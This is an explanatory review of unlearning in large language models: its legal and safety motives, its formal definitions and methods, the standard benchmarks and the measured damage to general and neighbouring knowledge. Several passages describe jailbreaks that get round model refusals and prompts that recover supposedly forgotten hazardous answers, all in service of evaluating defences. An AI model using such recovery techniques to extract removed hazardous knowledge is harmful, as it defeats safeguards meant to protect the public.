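# The costs of unlearning in large language models

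## What unlearning does and what counts as a cost

Unlearning changes a trained language model so that it no longer shows the influence of chosen data, or no longer produces chosen knowledge. Developers usually do this with a short round of extra training that works against the unwanted material, because retraining the model from scratch without that material would cost far too much. Early research dealt with classifiers, programs that sort images or records into categories. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 180 papers on unlearning in language models published since 2021.

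The extra training can damage more than the knowledge it targets. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, to lose knowledge that could help someone build a biological weapon. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) later asked the released model how virology relates to fields such as molecular biology and medicine. The original Zephyr answers this ordinary question well. The unlearned version produced a string of fragments that began "In- Nomen, the ac (A) to – the are (human)". Yet its score on MMLU, the broad exam that researchers most often use to check for damage, had fallen only from 58.5% to 57.4%.

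### Why developers unlearn

Much of the demand for unlearning comes from law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, for instance when they withdraw consent or when a company processed the data unlawfully. Copyright is another source of demand. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) cites the New York Times's suit against OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. If a court or regulator orders a company to remove such material, deleting the files does not change a model already trained on them.

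Developers can also use unlearning to remove hazardous knowledge. They already train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users get around the refusals with prompts known as jailbreaks. Li and colleagues argue that a model without the knowledge is safer, because a successful jailbreak would then yield nothing useful. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can do the unlearning before giving any customer access.

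Unlearning can target particular documents, as in a deletion request, or a topic such as bioweapons, wherever in the training data the model learned about it. Much of the disagreement about what unlearning is and what it costs comes from this difference.

### The forget set, the retain set and the retrained reference

The formal definition starts from documents. Let *D* be the whole of the training data and *F* the part that has to go, the forget set. The rest, *R* = *D* \ *F*, is the retain set. Training a new model from scratch on *R* alone gives the retrained reference, the model that would have existed had *F* never been in the data. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, write the requirement for approximate unlearning as

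$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\ \mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big) \le \tau$$

Here Θ′ is the unlearned model and Θ_R is the retrained one. Training involves chance, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models, and 𝓛 is the distribution of models that a procedure might yield. The distance between the unlearned model and the retrained reference must be at most a tolerance τ. Exact unlearning is stricter and requires the two distributions to be identical.

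The definition does not specify how to measure the distance. Dist may compare the models' parameters or their answers to a set of prompts. A common choice comes from differential privacy, a mathematical theory of how much a computation reveals about any single record. Under this measure, no outcome may be more than e^ε times as likely with one procedure as with the other, apart from a small allowance δ. Whatever the measure, Yoon and colleagues insist that the comparison be with retraining.

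Hardly anyone can retrain a large language model without the forget set to serve as a reference, because retraining is too expensive and outside auditors cannot see the proprietary data. Qiu and colleagues therefore settle for a looser goal, that the model should no longer memorize the forget set "while preserving all other content".

In practice, the retain set is also reduced to a modest collection of examples that developers mix into the unlearning to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged. It need not resemble the target. Li and colleagues used general text from Wikipedia. They had also collected biology papers for the purpose, but their method worked better when the retain set was unlike the forget set, because training on similar text tended to restore what they were removing. Their procedure therefore did not specifically protect elementary virology.

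### Four families of method

Most methods that alter the model itself belong to one of four families, though some combine two.

The most direct approach lowers the probability of the unwanted answer. Gradient ascent (GA) trains the model to increase its loss on the forget set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) is a variant with a bounded loss that treats the forget examples as dispreferred answers.

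Other methods scramble the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while producing an answer. Representation misdirection (RMU), the method used in the Zephyr case, pushes the activations on forget text towards a random direction while keeping those on the retain set near their old values.

In refusal training, developers train the model on questions about the target paired with replies such as "I do not know the answer." This changes the model's answers but may leave the underlying facts in the model.

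Counterfactual tuning instead trains the model on invented answers, such as a false account of a real person's life. The model then gives fluent but wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly.

Developers can also block a topic with filters or special prompts, which leave the model's parameters as they were.

### The standard tests

*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning, the de facto testbed for the field. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retention score is a harmonic mean of performance on questions about the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so a collapse on any one of these sharply lowers the whole score. Because the invented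 authors appear nowhere else, it takes little compute to make a reference model that never saw the forgotten ones, and TOFU judges forgetting by comparison with that model.

*MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses real text, with BBC news articles in one half of the test and the Harry Potter novels in the other. It measures retention with questions about material the model should keep, which is other news articles in the first half and a fan-written Harry Potter encyclopedia in the second. Retention is one of six criteria, alongside others such as verbatim copying, privacy and repeated requests. MUSE also includes a retrained reference.

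*RWKU* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 famous people as unlearning targets, about whom models have learned from many sources. It supplies only the target's name, with no forget or retain texts. It scores retention with questions on neighbouring facts, MMLU, and tests of reasoning, truthfulness, factual recall and fluency.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of four-choice questions on topics in biology, computer security and chemistry that are closely related to weapons work. Successful unlearning lowers a model's score towards 25%, the score expected from guessing. Li and colleagues check what the model retains with MMLU and with MT-Bench, in which a language model grades conversations from 1 to 10.

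*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU as a set of multiple-choice tasks in 57 subjects, some at school level and some at professional exam level. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) reports that it has about 14,000 questions. MMLU was not made for unlearning, and virology is only one of its subjects, so even a large drop in the virology score barely changes the average.

### Intended and unintended loss

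Li and colleagues used an early version of their method to lower Zephyr's score on the hazardous biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, which was the goal. The model's scores on MMLU's virology and computer security questions also fell steeply. Li and colleagues concede that the method "unlearns too much" in these two subjects, because it removed introductory knowledge of both.

Ko and colleagues count a loss as unintended when the original model answered a valid question well, the unlearned model answers it badly, and the forget set doesn't contain the answer. A request for information the developers meant to remove fails the last condition, so failing to answer it doesn't count as an unintended loss. The rule is easy to apply because it needs only the two models and the forget set.

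Judging an unlearned model against one retrained without the forget set is a different rule from Ko's, and it sometimes gives a different result. Yoon and colleagues consider a company that trained its model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning written by a rival's model, which made the company's model better at mathematics in general. A model retrained without that data would be worse at mathematics, including on problems outside the forget set, so an unlearned model that matches it must be worse too. Ko's rule would count this decline as unintended loss, but the retraining standard requires it. Conversely, if a fact in the forget set also appears in other documents that the company may lawfully use, the retrained model still answers questions about it, and an unlearned model that cannot has lost too much.

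On the strict definition, a drop in some score after unlearning is a cost only if the retrained reference would have done better. Researchers often overlook this condition. Ren and colleagues define the goal as closeness to the retrained model, and then infer that the unlearned model should respond accurately to any input outside the forget set. They call that preserved performance *utility*. The inference holds only if the forget set taught the model nothing that is useful elsewhere. That is a fair assumption when the forget set covers a few invented authors, but a doubtful one when it is a large body of biology papers.

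The Zephyr case does not depend on the choice of rule. No one has retrained Zephyr without the biology papers in the forget set, but it is hard to believe that such a model could not say how virology relates to medicine, a matter that any encyclopedia covers. It would certainly write grammatical English. The fragments are therefore over-forgetting, the loss of knowledge or ability outside the target. (The opposite fault, under-forgetting, is target knowledge that still comes out when someone puts the question differently.)

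When the target is a topic or a person, someone has to decide what knowledge it includes before anyone can count what else was lost. Jin and colleagues define this boundary by example. A model that has forgotten Stephen King should not know who wrote *The Shining*, but it should still know who plays Jack Torrance in the film. A different developer might reasonably want the model to forget the film too.

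Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels: general science, which they want to keep; weapons knowledge; and, between them, precursors such as expert virology and the techniques for reconstructing viruses. They remove the middle level to prevent access to the weapons level. Much of the middle level has legitimate uses, so even a perfectly precise method would remove knowledge that working virologists need, and this loss is a cost even though it is intended. Li and colleagues suggest that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and the original to approved researchers. They chose not to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the gain in safety outweighed the loss of general ability.

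### Whether suppression should count as unlearning

Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "unlearning" for removing a precisely specified forget set, with success measured against the retrained reference. They would therefore not call the Zephyr experiment unlearning. For other methods they propose terms such as suppression, editing, obfuscation and alignment.

Their main reason is that a goal like "forget how to make a bomb" is a policy. Someone must decide whether it covers only step-by-step instructions or also a good deal of ordinary chemistry, and that cannot be determined from the training data. Single facts raise the same problem. If a model must forget that Paris is the capital of France, someone must decide whether it may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital.

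They also object that the loose usage lets weak evidence pass for forgetting. Many papers count a model as having forgotten once it fails to give the reference answer. A model that refuses everything does very well on that measure, while a retrained model would often give a partly correct answer and score worse. Yoon and colleagues also cite studies in which a little further training, or just storing the parameters at lower precision, restored supposedly forgotten material.

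There is a good case for the wider usage. When the danger is that a user will extract a recipe for a pathogen, the developer needs to know whether the model will produce it, and a comparison with a model that nobody can afford to train does not help the developer decide. Ren and colleagues use "unlearning" for both aims and divide methods into those intended for removal and those intended for suppression. They argue that data-protection law may require removal, while filtering harmful knowledge may need only suppression.

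Li and colleagues also report some evidence that their method did more than hide the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations did little better than chance at recovering the answers to the hazardous questions. On a larger model, Yi-34B, an automated jailbreak succeeded against the original in fewer than 50 steps but still failed against the unlearned version after 2,500. However, the jailbreak test used only one prompt from each of two fields, so it is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone.

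Sorting methods by intention also has a problem, because a method's intended effect is a poor guide to its actual effect. Ren and colleagues list GA and NPO among the methods intended for removal, but Yoon and colleagues class both as suppression. Ren and colleagues also report findings that many removal methods may work like suppression in practice.

The two camps disagree less than their dispute over the word suggests. Yoon and colleagues accept "unlearning" as a general term, with qualifiers such as *data unlearning*, as long as each qualifier commits the researcher to a stated guarantee and a matching test. The general term is more useful for studying costs, because the same updates can do the same damage whether a developer is answering a deletion request or removing a hazard. The baseline, however, depends on the aim. A deletion claim should be tested against the retrained reference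 model or a good approximation of it. When the aim is to remove a hazardous topic, the natural comparison is with the original model, on everything outside a boundary that the developer has stated in advance.

Researchers have reported or looked for these kinds of cost:

- loss of general ability, from exam scores down to the capacity to write a coherent sentence;
- loss of related knowledge, which lies close to the target but outside it;
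- failures on harmless questions, including some with no visible connection to the target;
- invented answers, and refusals where no refusal is called for;
- weaker reasoning;
- damage that accumulates as one deletion request follows another;
- loss of privacy, when the unlearned model's behaviour gives away what the developer removed.

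## How forgetting updates damage general ability

A language model's facts and skills share parameters, so training it to forget an author's birthplace can also damage its grammar, its arithmetic and its recall of other people's birthplaces. The extent of the damage depends mainly on the loss function, which is the quantity that the extra training reduces, and on whether that loss keeps changing the model after it has forgotten the target.

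### Gradient ascent has no stopping point

Write p_θ(y|x) for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to the answer y after the question x. Ordinary training minimizes the negative logarithm of this probability. GA reverses the sign and minimizes, over the forget set F,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

In one update, the training program runs the model on a batch of forget examples, works out how each parameter affects this quantity, and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the quantity. The effect is easiest to see in the logits, the raw scores the model gives each candidate for the next token (a word or piece of a word) before converting them into probabilities. If the correct token has probability p, the step pushes its logit down with a force proportional to 1 − p and pushes every other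 token's logit up in proportion to that token's own probability.

Ordinary training contains the same factor, 1 − p, with the opposite sign. There, the factor approaches zero as p approaches 1, and the model stops changing. GA lowers p, so the factor grows. It is 0.1 when the answer has probability 0.9, rises to 0.99 when the probability has fallen to 0.01, and stays near 1 from then on. The GA loss also has no lower bound, because it is the logarithm of p. It is about −4.6 when p is one in a hundred and −23 when p is one in ten billion.

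Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyze gradient ascent (GA) on a simple classifier. Each GA step moves the output by a roughly constant amount, even on examples the classifier has already forgotten, so the distance from the original classifier grows in proportion to the number of steps. *Stable Forgetting* (2025) proves that the weights and gradients of a feedforward network can also grow without bound.

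When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran GA alone on TOFU, the model's utility soon dropped to zero and its answers became gibberish. On questions about the forgotten authors, the model briefly became more like the retrained reference, then less like it. The later decline makes sense because a model that never saw an author could still predict much of an answer's wording. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) reports a TOFU utility of 0.000 for GA and excludes it from a comparison of 14 methods, calling it "a degenerate boundary case, not a method".

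*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) argues that gradient ascent (GA) is not the inverse of training. GA was originally appealing because raising the loss on the forget set was expected to undo the training that had lowered it. But the original updates on that data started from different parameter values and alternated with updates on other data, and later training built on them. GA starts from the finished model and moves in whichever direction raises the forget-set loss most steeply from there.

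### What a retain term protects

The usual remedy adds ordinary training on the retain set R, with a weight λ:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}(\theta)-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in R}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

Researchers call this gradient difference. A common variant replaces the second term with the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions on the retain examples have moved from the original model's. Each update now adds a gradient that lowers the probability of the forget answers to one that restores the probability of the retain answers, and the model can settle where the two cancel.

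The retain gradient carries information only about the retain examples. If the forget gradient damages the model's French without raising the loss on an all-English retain set, nothing corrects the damage. Many such changes are possible when a model has billions of parameters and the retain set has only a few thousand examples. Training on the retain set protects other abilities only to the extent that they depend on the same parameters in a similar way.

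In *SAUL*, Choi, Yang and Park (2026) made a one-billion-parameter Llama model forget two of TOFU's invented authors while training it on the others, the retain set. In one version, accuracy on the retained authors fell from 90% to 65%. Accuracy on real authors, who were not in the retain set, fell from 81% to 41%. General facts were also absent from the retain set, but accuracy on them fell only from 80% to 78%, presumably because they have less in common with biographies of writers.

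### A push that fades and a push with a fixed destination

NPO keeps GA's direction but weakens the push as forgetting proceeds. Let r be the new probability of the answer divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}(\theta)=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big]$$

and its gradient is the GA gradient for each answer multiplied by a weight

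$$W=\frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}$$

At the first update the model has not changed, so r = 1 and W = 1, and NPO takes the same step as GA. With β = 0.1, a common setting, W falls to about 0.77 when the answer is a hundred times less likely than before (r = 0.01). At r = 10⁻¹⁰, r^β is 0.1, so W is 0.2/1.1, or about 0.18.

The ratio r compares the probabilities of whole answers, and an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a 20-token answer, r falls to about one in ten billion when each token becomes about a third as likely. A larger β weakens the updates sooner, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes GA. NPO never entirely stops pushing the answer's probability down, because the loss reaches its minimum of zero only when that probability is zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that the model drifts towards collapse exponentially more slowly than under GA, but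 not that the drift stops.

For RMU, the method of Li and colleagues, let h_θ(t) be the model's activation vector at a chosen layer for token t, h_0(t) the original model's, u a fixed random vector and c a number that sets its length. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{t\in F}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{t\in R}\,\lVert h_\theta(t)-h_0(t)\rVert^2$$

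When RMU updates a model on a sentence about viruses, the first term of its loss moves the activation of every token in the sentence part of the way towards the fixed random vector c·u. The second term pulls the activations on retain text back to their old values. The first term's pull weakens as the activations approach c·u and vanishes when they reach it, so RMU does not diverge as gradient ascent (GA) does.

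Representation misdirection damages general ability because its perturbation is poorly targeted. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticizes the perturbation for ignoring which features the activations carry. A sentence on vaccine history shares many features with one on making a virus more transmissible, and a retain set of unrelated text does little to train the model to treat the two differently.

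Refusal training and counterfactual tuning raise the probability of a replacement answer, so the ordinary brake applies to them.

### An early comparison of the objectives

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, devised a way to follow the damage update by update. They multiply two gradients together:

$$e=\nabla_\theta \mathcal{R}(D)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_u$$

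Here 𝓛_u is the unlearning loss and 𝓡(D) is the model's ordinary loss on some data D. If e is negative, a step that lowers the unlearning loss raises the ordinary loss on D. A developer wants e to be strongly negative on the forget set and zero or positive on everything else. Wang and colleagues point out that updates with both properties should exist as long as the two sets of data pull the parameters in different directions. If so, the damage outside the forget set is a flaw in present methods and isn't logically necessary.

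Wang and colleagues tested unlearning objectives without a retain term on Llama-2-7B, using about 60 updates to remove 5% of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark. Every objective harmed performance on the data the model was meant to retain. Under gradient ascent (GA), e, their measure of an objective's effect on performance, fell to around −350,000 on the forget set and fell similarly on the retained data. The changes were greatest in the early layers, where Wang and colleagues think the model stores general knowledge. Negative preference optimization (NPO) did less harm, partly because it gave more weight to examples that the model could forget with little damage to the retained data. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) lost about as much on the retained data as it gained in forgetting, and its results depended heavily on the choice of layer and of the scaling factor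 c.

Wang and colleagues attribute GA's excess to a factor of 1/p in its gradient, which grows as the answer becomes less probable. In the gradient with respect to the logits, this factor cancels with a factor of p and leaves the 1 − p described above, so both accounts describe the same fault. Wang and colleagues fix it by multiplying each token's term by a power of p, so the push shrinks to zero as the token becomes improbable.

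In full trials with a KL retain term, GA cut Llama-2-7B's TOFU utility from 0.63 to 0.54 when the forget set covered 1% of the authors, and to zero when it covered 5% or 10%. A larger forget set also meant more updates, because each run made five passes through it. At 10%, the repaired version kept a utility of 0.62 and NPO kept 0.51. A second score, which measures how much of the retained material the model still stores, fell much further under NPO, from 0.83 to 0.13.

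The gradient product describes one small step at a time and relies on a simplifying assumption about how steps combine, so its sign is more informative than its size. The models are also old. But the full trials, which did not rely on the gradient product, show the same damage.

### Too weak or too destructive

Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, argue that present methods tend either to leave the knowledge in place and easy to recover, or to cause general performance to collapse. The first failure makes the second more likely, because a developer who finds leftover knowledge will be inclined to train for longer.

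Their method deletes one token at a time from a question and measures how much less likely the model's answer becomes. The model relies most on the tokens whose deletion has the largest effect. They applied this test to GA and NPO, each with two kinds of retain term, as well as RMU and a method that overtrains a copy of the model on the forget set and then subtracts the resulting parameter changes from the original. They used three models with between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

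After moderate unlearning, a model that failed a question had usually stopped relying on the tokens that used to lead it to the answer. Adding a short instruction to focus on those words recovered, on average, 51% of the apparently forgotten answers about BBC news, 31% of those about Harry Potter and 54% of those on WMDP. Some of the recovered WMDP answers may be correct by chance, because the researchers tried many combinations of keywords for each question and WMDP questions have only four options.

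When trained longer to forget, the models produced nonsense, and in the researchers' example, no word of the question influenced the output. The researchers attribute this to a loss that penalizes every token in the text to be forgotten. In "When did Samuel Paty get killed?" only the name and "killed" identify the fact, but the training also disrupts the model's use of "when", "did" and "get", which it needs for other text.

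They also saved five versions of the model during each training run and scored each for recoverable answers and for nonsense. NPO with a KL term left answers recoverable early in training and produced nonsense later, with a partial compromise in between. RMU resisted collapse but left much of the knowledge recoverable. No method came close to avoiding both problems.

The dilemma is better supported than the explanation for the collapse. Zhang, Qian and colleagues did not train a version that spared the common words, which would have tested the explanation directly. Wang and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They applied NPO's weight to each token separately instead of to the whole answer, which raised the score for stored retained material from 0.13 to 0.45 in the 10% trial on Llama-2-7B. However, the token weights depend on how far each token's probability has already fallen, not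 on whether the token matters to the fact. The result therefore fits the explanation that training applies too much pressure at least as well as the explanation that it puts pressure on the wrong words.

### Utility losses measured in 2026

In *ShadowBench*, Maharjan and Liu (2026) tried to make two newer models forget Elon Musk, using 300 questions and answers about him. Their retain set combined material on neighbouring public figures with general instructions. They measured perplexity, which is roughly how many tokens a model is choosing among at each step. A rise in perplexity on the utility text means the model predicts general text less well. As a sanity check, they used multiple-choice questions about the neighbouring figures.

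| Model and method | Perplexity on forget set | Perplexity on utility text | Sanity-check accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 2.5 | 5.0 | 100% |
| GA | 128 | 13.1 | 76.8% |
| Gradient difference with KL | 70 | 11.6 | 73.7% |
| NPO with KL | 2,531 | 34.2 | 75.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, original | 2.5 | 4.7 | 100% |
| GA | 4.8 × 10¹⁰ | 57.5 | 48.4% |
| Gradient difference with KL | 2.1 × 10⁹ | 27.2 | 52.0% |
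| NPO with KL | 6,730 | 82.3 | 36.5% |

The original models score 100% because Maharjan and Liu kept only questions that those models had answered correctly. Any change could therefore only lower the score, and some of the drop may be noise. But after NPO, Llama scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

The two models seem to fail in opposite ways. Qwen, a reasoning model, kept about three quarters of its accuracy on the neighbours but had hardly forgotten Musk. It still wrote his name in its reasoning on roughly nine in ten indirect questions about him. Llama lost most of its knowledge of him along with much else, which Maharjan and Liu describe as forgetting through non-specific destruction of the weights.

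Their search over training settings suggests that much of the contrast comes from how far they took the unlearning in each model. Among the versions whose utility perplexity stayed below 100, they aimed to pick the one with the highest forget-set perplexity, which for Llama was in the billions. Earlier in training, gradient difference had given Llama a forget-set perplexity of 2,556 and a utility perplexity of 12.8, compared with 4,472 and 13.7 for Qwen. General damage was therefore about the same at comparable levels of forgetting. Llama's general ability does break down sooner, however. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, three passes of GA left utility perplexity at 13 for Qwen and 4.9 × 10¹⁹ for Llama.

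The search also shows that the retain term may do little to preserve utility. In that Llama run, adding the KL term kept utility perplexity to 535,000, far lower than with GA alone, but the model was still useless. On Qwen, the term barely changed utility.

A method can also preserve utility by forgetting less. *EvoMU* (2026) compares methods on TOFU when the target is to forget 10% of the authors. It finds that some methods, including UNDIAL, greatly reduce utility, while RMU preserves it but forgets too little. A fair comparison of utility therefore has to hold the amount of forgetting roughly constant.

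### Stopping once the model has forgotten enough

Choi and colleagues build that idea into the training. Their method, SAUL, treats forgetting as a condition to satisfy, with a threshold α that the developer sets:

$$\min_\theta \mathcal{L}_R(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathcal{L}_F(\theta)\ge\alpha$$

𝓛_R and 𝓛_F are the model's ordinary losses on the retain and forget sets. A multiplier λ controls the strength of the push, and each update resets it to

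$$\lambda^{+}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\mu(\alpha-\mathcal{L}_F(\theta))\big)$$

where μ sets how quickly it reacts. While the forget loss is below α, λ grows and the push strengthens. Once the loss exceeds α, λ shrinks, and when it reaches zero the program skips the forget step and trains only on the retain set. If the forget loss drops below α again, the push can return. SAUL also trains the model so that small changes to its parameters are less likely to undo the result, and it keeps separate running statistics for the two kinds of step.

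In the trial with two forgotten authors, Choi and colleagues tuned most methods to nearly the same low overlap with the forgotten answers. GPT-5.1 then judged the models' answers about retained authors, real authors and world facts, and the researchers took the harmonic mean of the three results. The original model scored 81.9, SAUL 72.8, and SAUL without its stopping rule 57.3. Most of the difference between the two versions of SAUL came from questions about real authors, where accuracy was 71% with the rule and 41% without it. Adding the rule to three other methods raised their scores by two to five points. This is good evidence that part of the damage comes from updates that the stopping rule would prevent.

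Continuing to update a model after it has forgotten the target causes only part of the damage. Even with its stopping rule, SAUL reduced accuracy on the retained authors from 90% to 68% to forget 40 questions. When the target was 10% of the authors, SAUL scored 76.9, while a competing method with no stopping rule scored 79.7. On WMDP, all methods brought hazardous knowledge close to the level of guessing, but MMLU fell from 58.1% to 54.2% under SAUL and to 54.0% under BLUR, which has no threshold. SAUL also needs more computation, with one run taking 267 seconds compared with 164 for a simpler baseline.

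The main weakness is the threshold, α, because the developer has to choose it and Choi and colleagues offer no general method for choosing it. They set it at 10 for TOFU. If the loss is an average over tokens, as is usual, a loss of 10 means that the model typically gives each correct token a probability of about one in 22,000, including the predictable ones.

In MUSE's Harry Potter test, a badly placed threshold made SAUL remove far more than retraining without the books would have. The retrained reference still answers 28.9% of the questions about the forgotten books, while SAUL's model answers 0.8%. SAUL's model also scores 48.3% on the retention questions, down from 66.9% for the original model. Removing the books did not require that loss, since the retrained reference scores 74.5% on the same questions.

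## Loss of knowledge close to the forgotten topic

Unlearning tends to do more unintended damage to topics that resemble the target than to unrelated ones. After a developer removes knowledge of dangerous virology, a model is more likely to fail questions about ordinary influenza than questions about film history. Researchers call this spread the ripple effect, a term from earlier work on editing single facts in models.

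Rinberg, Bhalla and colleagues (2025), in *RippleBench*, define the ripple effect as a function of distance. Let U(θ, c′) be the accuracy of model θ on questions about topic c′, with θ the original model and θ′ the unlearned one. Let K_x be the set of topics at distance x from the target c. Then

$$\mathcal{R}_c(x)=\frac{1}{|K_x|}\sum_{c'\in K_x}\big[U(\theta,c')-U(\theta',c')\big]$$

If average accuracy on topics at distance 50 falls from 70% to 64%, the ripple effect at that distance is six percentage points. A developer wants the effect to be large close to the target and small far away. Rinberg and colleagues take no position on how large it should be in between, because that depends on how much related knowledge the developer means to remove.

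### How RippleBench finds a topic's neighbours

The test starts from the 1,273 biology questions in WMDP. A language model assigns each question a topic, such as *Bacillus anthracis* for a question about how anthrax toxin forms. This produced 584 seed topics. For each seed, a search program ranks English Wikipedia articles by how similar their text is to the topic and keeps the top 1,000. An article's distance from the topic is its rank. Language models then extract facts from each article and turn them into five multiple-choice questions, which the original and the unlearned model both answer. The full set has 352,961 questions.

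An early version of *RippleBench* uses viral evolution as its example. The article nearest to that topic is on Adnaviria, a group of viruses, and one fact extracted from it is that these viruses infect acid-loving archaea. The resulting question is which organisms adnaviruses infect, and bacteria are among the wrong answers. The 100th-nearest article is on the taxonomy of wheat.

Other topics have many more close relatives on Wikipedia. For influenza B virus, the neighbours run as follows:

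| Rank | Examples of neighbouring articles |
|---|---|
| Up to 10 | Influenza A virus, H3N2 |
| 10–50 | Avian influenza, viral pneumonia |
| 50–100 | Rhinovirus, enterovirus |
| 100–250 | Virus-like particle, positive-strand RNA virus |
| 250–500 | Herd immunity, DNA sequencing |
| Above 500 | Berkeley DB (a database program), lists of films |

An article at a given rank can therefore be closely related to one seed and irrelevant to another. Rinberg and colleagues collected 5,249 responses from online workers to check the ranking and the questions. When one article was among a seed's first ten and the other was far down the list, 85–97% of the workers' judgements agreed with the ranking. When both articles were distant, agreement was no better than chance, so the ranking is informative only for broad bands of distance. On an easy subset of the biosecurity questions, workers scored 76% with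 the extracted facts and 48% without. That gap was stable across distances, which is some evidence that the questions don't get worse further from the seed.

Overlap between the seeds is a bigger problem. The unlearning targets all the hazardous biology at once, and an article on herd immunity that is far from influenza B may be very close to another seed. RippleBench counts the article at both distances. The average question appears at nearly eight distances, so some of the loss recorded far from one seed happened close to another. This probably makes the damage look more far-reaching than it is. Rinberg and colleagues chose this way of counting for simplicity, and note that one could count each topic only at its smallest distance.

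### What eight methods lost

Rinberg and colleagues tested models from *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which used eight methods to remove hazardous biology knowledge from Llama-3-8B-Instruct. All eight methods lowered accuracy on the topics nearest the forgotten one. The loss generally shrank with distance, but some was still visible beyond rank 50.

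The table shows the pattern for five of the methods alongside the scores that Che and colleagues reported. ELM (Erasure of Language Memory) trains the model to imitate one that knows nothing about the target. RR (representation rerouting) turns the activations on target text towards unrelated directions, and PB&J also changes activations. GradDiff is short for gradient difference. TAR adds training meant to stop anyone from restoring the knowledge later.

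| Method | WMDP biology | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) | Accuracy on neighbouring topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 64% | 7.8 | High at every distance |
| ELM | 24% | 59% | 7.6 | Drops nearby, then recovers smoothly |
| RR | 26% | 61% | 7.6 | Drops moderately nearby, almost normal far away |
| PB&J | 31% | 63% | 7.8 | Drops moderately nearby, almost normal far away |
| GradDiff | 25% | 52% | 1.3 | Drops by more than 25% nearby and stays low |
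| TAR | 28% | 54% | 1.2 | Drops by more than 25% nearby and stays low |

The steep, lasting drops of GradDiff and TAR mostly reflect general damage to the models rather than ripples. Che and colleagues report that both models often struggled with basic fluency, which would hurt them on any topic. ELM's curve looks much more like a ripple. ELM also had the lowest WMDP score of the eight methods, so strong forgetting doesn't have to ruin distant topics. Still, when Rinberg and colleagues followed the methods through training, those that forgot more at rank 1 also tended to lose more at ranks 50 and 500.

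Repeating the test with ELM on Mistral-7B, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B produced curves nearly identical to Llama's, which suggests that the shape of the ripple depends more on the method than on the model.

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) give a simpler breakdown by distance. They sorted Wikipedia passages into ten subject clusters and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They applied GA, NPO and UNDIAL to a Llama and a Qwen model. UNDIAL trains the model on an adjusted version of its own predictions. In all six combinations of method and model, perplexity rose most on the forget set, less on other passages from the same cluster, and least on the other clusters.

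For GA on Llama-3.1-8B, they also tested whether the model could still answer questions about the passages:

| Passages | Rise in perplexity | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forget set | 5.0-fold | 9.3 points |
| Same cluster | 3.5-fold | 3.6 points |
| Other clusters | 2.3-fold | 2.9 points |

Under GA, subjects close to the forgotten topic lost only 0.7 points more than unrelated subjects did, so most of the damage to them was general, as expected from a method with no retain term. NPO and UNDIAL did far less damage, raising perplexity on the forget set by no more than 65%.

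Su and colleagues could also predict much of the spread before any unlearning. For GA on Llama, their best predictor explained about 82% of the variation in how much damage spread from the forget set to other text, when tested on subjects left out of its training. On a further held-out subject, the three predictors they tried explained between 57% and 71%. The most useful signals were measures of similarity between the forget set and the other text. A developer could use such a predictor to reject a risky forget set before running the unlearning.

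### The gap between WMDP and its nearest neighbours

Rinberg and colleagues also found that the unlearned models did much worse on the WMDP questions than on questions about the closest topics, a gap they call "the bomb next door". They conclude that the methods suppress particular examples and leave the underlying concept largely intact. The early version of *RippleBench* reported that forgetting depended more on whether a topic came from WMDP than on its distance from the forgotten topic.

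If that is right, unlearning leaves intact hazardous knowledge just outside what the test questions cover, and damages harmless knowledge further away.

The gap may be smaller than it looks. It shrinks considerably when Rinberg and colleagues plot accuracy against text similarity instead of rank, because even the top-ranked article can be about something else. For example, the article ranked closest to the one on Agent Orange, the herbicide, is about an album of the same name.

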